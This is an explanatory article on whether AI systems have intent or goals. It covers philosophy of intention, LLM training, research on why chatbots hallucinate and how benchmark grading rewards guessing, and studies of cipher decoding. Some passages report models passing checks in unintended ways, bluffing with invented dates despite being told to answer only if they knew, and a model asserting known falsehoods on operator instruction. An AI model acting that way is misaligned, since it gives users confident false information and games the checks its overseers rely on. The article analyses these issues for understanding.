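# Whether AI systems have intent or goals, and how their makers' objectives shape what they do

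## What intent and goals mean, and how a generative model is trained

A generative model is a computer system that produces new text, images or sound after training on a very large number of existing examples. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute which words could plausibly come next in a text. Companies train them first on text that people wrote, then on examples, ratings and rewards that the companies choose. The finished systems answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Users and journalists tend to describe what these systems do as they would describe a person's actions, saying that a chatbot "tried" to answer or "meant" to deceive. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such words are ever literally true of a language model.

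Suppose a user asks a chatbot to look over a letter to a landlord, and the chatbot rewrites the whole letter. When the user complains, the chatbot replies, "I wanted to help." For that sentence to be true, it isn't enough that people often write it after overstepping. The chatbot learned from what people write, so it could produce the sentence whether or not it wanted anything. It also isn't enough that the company selling the chatbot wanted it to help.

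### Four things people call "the goal"

The word "goal" is confusing partly because it is used for four different things, which a sniffer dog can illustrate. The *designers' purpose* is what the people behind a system want it to do. The border agency that buys the dog wants it to help keep drugs out of the country. The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down. In training, the dog gets a ball each time it sits down beside a suitcase with drugs in it, so the training objective is the number of rewarded alerts. When a handler has the dog search the bags from a single flight, that search is the *assigned task*. The *acquired goal* is an outcome that the trained system itself represents and steers towards, if there is one.

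These can differ. Suppose the trainer always knows which suitcase holds the drugs and tenses a little as the dog gets near it. A dog that learns to watch the trainer will then collect as many balls as a dog that learns the smell, and their training records will look identical. At the airport, where the handler doesn't know which suitcase holds drugs, only the dog that learned the smell is useful. The agency's purpose and the training score are the same for both dogs, so to find out which one the agency has bought, somebody has to hide drugs where the trainer can't know about them and see what the dog does.

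In the chatbot's case, the company wants a useful product, training reduced prediction error and raised ratings, and the user assigned the task of checking a letter. "I wanted to help" is a claim about an acquired goal, which is separate from all three. The comparison with the dog fails here because hardly anyone doubts that dogs want things, whereas a language model may have no acquired goal.

### What it takes to have an intention

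The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and doing one thing with the further intention of achieving another. The chatbot's sentence is an example of the third, because it gives a further intention for rewriting the letter. Philosophers have given quite different accounts of what the three forms have in common.

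Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person answers, "I did not know I was doing that." Her best-known example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. If he knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, he has given no reason for poisoning anyone. Anscombe then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. She denied that calling an action intentional adds some extra feature to it. Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, explains that she saw the intention as an aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. "I wanted to help" has the form of an answer to Anscombe's question, which is probably why it sounds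 so convincing. But a model trained on human text can give an answer of that form for almost anything it has done, so the form is weak evidence of intent.

Donald Davidson thought that an account like this leaves out causation. In a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. For example, a nephew who hopes for an inheritance may visit his aunt simply out of affection. For Davidson, a reason consists of a "pro attitude", such as wanting something or feeling bound to do it, and a belief that the action fits that attitude. The pair is the reason why someone acted only if it caused the action. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action, and the man's wanting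 the light on explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

Davidson later came to treat intending as the basic notion, and most philosophers since have taken intention to be a mental state that explains action. On such a view, the chatbot's sentence is true if one state inside the model represented the user being better off, another represented rewriting the letter as a way to achieve that, and together they caused the rewriting. Researchers can look for this mechanism, but they would also have to check how the states led to the action, because an intention can cause an action without making it intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, but whose intention makes them so nervous that they shake unintentionally.

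Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) ties intention to planning. People settle in advance what they will do, and these plans coordinate their later conduct. Intentions therefore have to fit together in a way that desires don't. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but can't rationally intend to do both. Bratman also imagined a player who aims at a target in each of two video games, one with each hand, knowing that the machines shut down if both shots are about to land. The player hits one target intentionally. But the two attempts were alike, so a player who intended to hit that target must also have intended to hit the other, and nobody can rationally intend both while knowing that hitting both is impossible. Bratman concluded that acting intentionally requires intending something, though not always the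 very thing done. He would therefore check whether a machine holds to an aim over many steps, searches for means, and drops whatever conflicts with the aim. A chatbot has almost no room to do this in a single reply, but a system that works on one task for hours has plenty.

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, started from prediction instead. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or from what its maker designed it to do, which is enough for an alarm clock. The observer can also treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and it is usually the only practical way to predict a chess computer's moves when playing against it. For Dennett, any system much of whose behaviour this method reliably predicts is a believer in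 the fullest sense, with no further fact to discover. A thermostat barely qualifies. The lectern in Dennett's lecture room does not, because saying that it stays put out of a desire to remain at the centre of the civilised world gives the audience no predictive power they didn't already have. An observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective matter. "I wanted to help" could therefore be true without any particular mechanism behind it, provided that crediting the chatbot with that wish predicts its conduct better than a description of its design does.

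Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried this out on ChatGPT 3.5. He asked it questions about the novelist Balzac, including where an admirer should go to see the town where he married. He concluded that one could predict the general content of the answers only by attributing to the program the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. He saw no reason to attribute to it a desire to inform or advise anyone, since it has no needs that doing so would serve. The only desire he attributed to it was to play what he called the chat game, which consists of producing replies that count as cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On that reading, the output "I wanted to help" is a good move in the game but is literally false.

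### Aboutness and consciousness

Intention is easily confused with *intentionality*, the philosophical term for aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, though an iceberg isn't about anything. Intending, believing, fearing and hoping are among the many states with this feature. John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) separates such states by their "direction of fit". A belief that there is milk in the fridge is supposed to match the world, so it is mistaken if the fridge is empty. With an intention to buy milk, the world is supposed to come to match the intention, which is unfulfilled rather than mistaken if that doesn't happen. A system might therefore have states that are about things without intending anything.

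Philosophers also disagree about where aboutness comes from. Dennett and Haugeland describe an American vending machine that enters a particular physical state when it receives a quarter. That state counts as detecting a quarter, and the same response to a metal slug counts as an error, because of the shared intention of the machine's designers, owners and users. If the machine is shipped to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, which put it in the same state, its response to an American quarter becomes a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Many philosophers hold that all artefacts have only this borrowed kind of aboutness and that minds have an original kind. Dennett and Haugeland think it more promising to deny that human thoughts are special in this way.

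Consciousness is also a separate question. According to Klawitter, Searle held that a conscious state such as anxiety need not be about anything, and that a belief is still about something when the person isn't thinking about it. Evidence that a model has goals would not show that it feels anything. Millière and Buckner (2026) likewise say in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a system could have some limited form of agency without being conscious.

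### Pretraining: learning to continue text

Training a chatbot begins with *pretraining*. Developers collect a huge body of text and computer code, often trillions of words, and cut it into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns each token into a list of numbers and refines these lists layer by layer, using the surrounding tokens. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the network connect "it" with "class". The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", a decent model gives "be" a high probability.

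The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the *loss*. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident misses are expensive. Over a text of N tokens the training objective is the average:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

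The program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect L, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. Pretraining consists entirely of repeating these steps on more text. To generate text, the finished model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

The formula contains p and the actual next token, and it has no term for truth. Suppose that a collection of texts contains many sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is", that 60% of them end with "Canberra", which is right, and that 40% end with "Sydney", which is wrong. (Treat each city as a single token, and suppose that nothing earlier in the texts tells the two groups apart.) If the model gives "Canberra" probability q and "Sydney" the remaining 1 − q, its average loss on this token is

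L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero exactly where q = 0.6.

| Probability given to "Canberra" | Loss when the text has "Canberra" | Loss when the text has "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.673 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.696 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.848 |

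A model that is nearly certain of the right answer does much worse by this measure than one that copies the split. When a model that has copied the split draws its next token at random according to those probabilities, it writes "Sydney" four times in ten. The model is working as trained, because copying the split minimizes the objective. An operator can make the model always pick the most likely token. That would give "Canberra" every time here, but it would give "Sydney" every time if most of the writers had been careless.

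The 60/40 prediction depends on the assumption that nothing earlier in the text separates the two groups. When the earlier text contains a clue, such as the layout of an encyclopedia entry, the model lowers its loss by using it, and its probabilities after encyclopedia-like text can then be far better than 60/40. So training on prediction rewards knowledge of the world up to a point. It rewards knowing what a text of this sort would say next, which is very often what is true.

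### Post-training and agents

Pretraining produces what engineers call a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. It may respond to a question with four more questions, as if continuing a school worksheet. *Post-training* turns the base model into a product.

Developers usually start by assembling prompts paired with good replies. They train the model on these examples, typically with the same −log p loss as before, so that it learns to continue a prompt as a helpful assistant would.

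Next, people compare replies to the same prompt and say which they prefer. In a common version, the developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the developers adjust it until the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is close to 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 2 points higher than B, the rater has about an 88% chance of preferring A. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. AI systems can also supply the comparisons. Either way, the objective is predicted approval, which is not the same as benefit to the user.

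For tasks with a checkable result, developers can train a model without relying on people's opinions of its answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program checks the final answer or runs the tests, and training makes what the model wrote in its successful attempts more probable. Much of that text is a *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Because no one has to write an example solution, the model can find methods that no one demonstrated, including ways of passing the check that no one wanted. The chain of thought isn't a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether the reasoning is logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

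The word "reward" can mislead, because the sniffer dog gets a ball and plainly enjoys it, whereas a language model gets nothing. The model's reward is a number that the training program uses to compute changes to the weights. Those changes may or may not produce a system that represents reward, approval or the user's welfare and steers towards it. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by the philosopher Leonard Dung that language models show goal-directedness in pursuing "accurate text prediction or reward maximization". That is a rather quick step from the training objective to an acquired goal, since the same objective produced both the watchful dog and the smelling dog.

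A model becomes an *agent* when a developer puts it in a loop with tools. An ordinary program sends the model a task and a list of actions it may take, such as searching the web or running commands on a computer. When the model's text contains a command in the agreed format, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the program stops it. The model is still producing tokens, but some of them now cause the program to delete files or send emails. Developers also apply task rewards to whole runs, so that long chains of steps ending in success become more probable.

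Agents make the question of goals harder to dismiss. Frankish would ascribe many desires to a person and only one to a chatbot because a person's talk is bound up with a vast amount of other behaviour, and the wider set of desires makes sense of it all. An agent that tests a program, finds a fault and repairs it supplies some of that other behaviour, so his argument leaves more room for ascribing goals to it than to ChatGPT 3.5. Another philosopher, Patrick Butlin, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner, who discuss his work, think many of these systems arguably meet that standard. Butlin sets a higher bar for *desires*, requiring among other things a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, and most such agents get their goals from their designers.

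Today's leading systems are trained through prediction, examples, ratings, task rewards and practice with tools, so "It only predicts the next word" describes one stage of their training. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but after post-training those probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what a human author would have written, because rewards have also changed them. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's prediction objective that prediction is all the model does. They argue that this inference fails even for a base model, because an objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does.

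Their clearest illustration is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Other researchers later found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and that when they altered the record of one square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. This record may be patchy, since further work suggests that the model relies on many local rules of thumb, which sometimes conflict. There is also no evidence that the model looks ahead at future moves or tries to win.

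## Why a chatbot invented a researcher's birthday

In May 2025 a group of researchers asked a chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and identifies the chatbot in a footnote as DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), mentions only "a widely used chatbot", which is easy to mistake for ChatGPT. ChatGPT did invent an answer to a different question, the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, as did DeepSeek's chatbot and Meta's Llama. The other two also got his university wrong, naming Harvard and MIT instead of Carnegie Mellon.

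Researchers call a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*, though the model isn't perceiving anything. Some hallucinations repeat false statements from the training text, but Kalai and his co-authors set out to prove that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

### Writing statements and judging them

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free training text. No proof can therefore show that all language models err, so the researchers had to find something about ordinary pretraining that rules these models out.

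They compare writing with a task that ought to be easier, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a finite collection of plausible texts and split it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts, appearing in the same proportions as in real writing, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can sit this test, because it gives every text a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, count the model as labelling the text valid. Otherwise count it as labelling the text invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that

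error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items mislabelled) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Here the requirement is weaker. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts above the cut-off and the share of real writing that those texts make up.

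The proof has two cases, because a model can label an error as valid or a valid text as invalid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model labels it valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes each error it mislabels more than twice as often as that error appears in the test. In the second case, if the valid texts labelled invalid make up 30% of real writing, they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model also gives 30% of its probability to texts below the cut-off. Valid texts can take up little of that 30%, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must go to errors.

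For example, suppose the training text never mentions Kalai's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model labels them all invalid. It is wrong only on the valid half of the test, which gives a misclassification rate of 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

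Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know", and 10% of real answers to such questions do the same. This model never makes an error, but it gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 where real writing has 0.1, so δ is 0.9. The true date makes up the other 90% of real answers, or 45% of the test, and the model mislabels it. Twice 0.45 is 0.9, which δ cancels, so the bound drops to just below zero and no longer implies that the model must make errors. The same is true of a model that only repeats its training text, because it gives no probability to anything new.

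Pretraining doesn't produce models like these, because they have a very high −log p loss. The abstaining model gives every actual date a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. More generally, if a model gave its high-probability texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss, so training tends to correct the excess. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this account.

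As with "Sydney" in the earlier example, a base model that invents a date is working as trained. A forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain without saying whether it will rain, but a model generating text has to write a particular date.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list the facts that a model has never seen, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing. Suppose a birdwatcher in a new country records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the notebook. Then roughly 20% of future sightings will be of species not yet in the notebook.

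Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Their *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. They prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 0.20. The term 2/364 takes off about 0.005 and the term with N takes off about 0.015, so a calibrated base model must give a wrong date about 18% of the time or more. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The bound is nearly as high as it could be, because the researchers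 also describe a calibrated method that would err at most about 20.1% of the time on the 100 million statements.

They usually give a shorter version, in which a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear once. The model could remember every birthday it read only once and still make these errors, because the 18% comes from people whose birthdays it never read.

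The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, that answers are random and independent, that there is one way to write each answer, and that questions come in the same proportions as in the training text. Real conditions are mostly worse, and the researchers expect more errors when the training text contains falsehoods or when a fact can be written in several ways. The result is limited to facts like birthdays because it assumes that answers have no pattern. Spelling has patterns, so base models rarely misspell words. Models also rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear so often in the training text that their singleton rate is close to zero.

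The explanation for invented birthdays fits invented references less well. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat the titles of books and articles in many places, so the singleton rate should be low, yet chatbots have been notorious for inventing references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That seems right, and it probably also explains the errors about Kalai's dissertation, but it is a different explanation from the one for birthdays. Some other errors come from how a model takes in text. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word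 letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

The chatbot in DeepSeek's app had also been through post-training, and the researchers had told it to answer only if it knew. The argument about pretraining explains why the model gave a date so readily, but not why post-training failed to teach it to decline when it didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench,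 where AI graders mark replies to real users' requests out of ten. The graders are instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some faults, such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could easily score less than an invented answer.

A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, but the researchers say that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, which favours methods that produce models that guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, co-author Santosh Vempala (2025) goes further and says that post-training itself penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. That must be true of any training run that rewards only correct final answers. It is unknown how much of DeepSeek-V3's guessing came from such rewards, and Vempala describes the work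 as "entirely theoretical".

The score can therefore fail to reflect the designers' purpose. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but right-or-wrong grading gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score.

The remedy that the researchers propose is one that some school exams have used for a long time, which is to take off points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect

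c − (1 − c) × L

points from answering. This is above zero when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set t equal to L/(1 + L) and solve for L, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

If a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. For 75% it is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, an error that the 2026 version corrects.) The researchers would also state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large.

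OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The table shows both models rescored, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that never answers |
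|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two percentage points, but it loses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2/49 of a point. That penalty corresponds to asking a model to answer only if it is at least about 4% confident. Hardly anyone would want a chatbot to state a birthday with less confidence than that. gpt-5-thinking-mini also did poorly, because even though it abstained often, it was right on fewer than half of the questions it answered. At a penalty of 1 or more, it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

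Rescoring old answers is a little unfair, since nobody had told the models about a penalty. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA again, with and without telling them how the answers would be graded. Without being told, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and abstained on 63.2%. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5% and was right on 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. By these figures, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

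### Whether better grading would solve the problem

The 2025 paper limits the claim that hallucination is inevitable to base models. Many writers have made the claim without that limit, and Kalai and Vempala themselves published a paper in 2024 called *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. OpenAI adds that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some of the language has to estimate its confidence.

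These examples show that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but the program with the fixed list can't answer most of what people ask. Other theoretical work the researchers cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A general chatbot could probably get close to zero hallucinations only by often declining to answer, or by estimating very accurately which questions it can answer correctly. Letting it search the web helps, but some birthdays aren't online, and right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing.

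Whether new grading would be enough is less certain. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This would very likely have caught the invented birthday. The safeguard reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would have left the safeguard out. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the safeguard raised Grok 4's average score per question from 0.02 to 0.21. When the researchers wrote the grading rule into the questions, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty, including zero. At zero, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

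New grading would therefore make developers more likely to adopt such techniques, but it does less to change existing models. The researchers told all four models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which amounts to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong one. Without the safeguard, each model still gave so many wrong answers that it would have scored better by always abstaining. This isn't strong evidence against the proposal, because developers had presumably trained the models under the old grading. The study didn't train a model under the new grading, which would be the more informative experiment.

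Companies also decide how to run their own tests. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the system card, the technical report OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. A penalty for wrong answers won't help much if outsiders can't tell how a company got its score.

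Users might well switch to a chatbot that guessed if theirs answered "I don't know" to half of their questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. SimpleQA is much harder than ordinary use (one question asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president), so most people would see fewer refusals. Still, many people probably agree with WildBench's instructions, which rank an unhelpful reply below a flawed one. A chatbot can be honest in ways that annoy users less, such as answering "sometime in autumn" or asking for more context. How cautious it should be also depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. Users rarely say how sure they need the chatbot to be, so it would have to judge that as well. There is little evidence yet about how often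 people would accept a chatbot declining to answer.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

Models have improved a lot on this problem since DeepSeek-V3 answered the question about Kalai. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Its main score, which ranges from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize abstaining. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version the firm introduced in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The two scores understate the improvement, because the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

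Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and gives no answer, or only a partial one, to about 9%. So when it lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The firm reports this proportion separately as the "hallucination rate", meaning wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. Next, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates that it has only about 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. That fits OpenAI's point about Māori. A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate, so the rate isn't much use without the accuracy figure.

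Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than the older Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so it would score higher on a test that counted only right answers, but its net score is slightly lower.

Abstaining is easy to grade when a question has no true answer. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers made up 200 species names and asked 57 models about them. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, 33.6% of the replies made a claim about a species that doesn't exist. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, to 92% for a small Llama model. Both were allowed to answer "NA", so the difference must lie in the models themselves, most likely in how their developers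 trained them.

### Whether the model was bluffing

Kalai and colleagues compare a model that guesses to a student who bluffs in an exam. The student is being mildly deceptive, because they know they don't have the answer and want the examiner to think otherwise. DeepSeek-V3 can look deceptive in the same way, because it was explicitly told to answer only if it knew and gave three dates anyway.

The dates don't look like an outright lie, because a liar would have known the real birthday, and there's no sign that the model had it. They don't look like an honest mistake either, since someone who is wrong about a date usually gives the same wrong date each time. Frankish attributed to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv because that belief predicted its answers. No belief about Kalai's birthday would have predicted DeepSeek-V3's varying answers, so by Frankish's method the model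 had no belief about it.

Bluffing is harder to rule out, because a bluffer has no belief about the date either. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is likely to be right. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained where it would have been wrong, so it must have some way of separating the questions it can answer from the others. DeepSeek-V3 may have had a similar signal and still produced a date. But a bluffer also wants the reader to believe something, and the derivations above don't assume that the model wants anything. Pretraining leaves the model with probabilities spread over many dates, grading favours an answer over "I don't know", and drawing a token produces the date. Since this process would produce a confident falsehood without any intent to deceive, the falsehood alone is very weak evidence of intent.

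Other falsehoods need a different explanation. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to comply when an operator instructs it to assert claims it "knows to be false", provided it judges the harm to be low. If Anthropic is right that the model has the correct answer in those cases, a gap in its knowledge can't explain why it gives a false one.

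## Why models decoded likely sentences better than unlikely ones

A chatbot that invents a birthday is missing a fact, but when it decodes a cipher, the user can supply both the message and the rule, and then only one answer is right. Yet in 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the right answer was an ordinary sentence and only 13% when it was a jumble of words. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this pattern from the way such models learn, which is by predicting each word from the words before it (autoregression).

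The researchers borrowed their method from biology and cognitive science. To explain a system's quirks, they ask what problem it developed to solve, then look at tasks where being adapted to that problem hurts performance. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on hidden food. The human taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce and is harmful now that sugary, fatty food is cheap. A language model is trained mainly to predict internet text, so the researchers expected it to do better with likely text even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

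They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for goal. The goal here is the training objective, and the prediction doesn't depend on the model having any goal of its own.

### One rule, very different scores

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. To decode "urer" with a shift of 13, you count back 13 places from each letter. U, the 21st letter, becomes the 8th, H. R, the 18th, becomes the 5th, E. Counting back from E wraps past A to R, and the last R gives another E, so the word is "here". With a shift of 2, "here" would be "jgtg", and you would decode it the same way but count back 2 places. A program of a few lines can decode every shift equally well.

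To vary how likely the answer was, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from a news site. They had another model replace some of the words with unlikely ones, which turned "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the words gave a third, even less likely set. They also compared common and rare versions of the same task, and common and rare inputs. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores. (Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay".)

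| What varied | Task | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Input | Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |
| Task | Decode a shift of 1, or a shift of 2 | 82% | 2% |
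| Task | Join the first letters of some words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |

GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on each of the other 22. Those three are the most common shifts in internet text. A shift of 1 is the textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on web forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Frequency doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the researchers' sample.

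GPT-4 probably did badly at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order because the task is rare, rather than because going backwards is harder. Web pages mention reverse alphabetical order about 150 times less often than alphabetical order. They mention ascending and descending numerical order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending.

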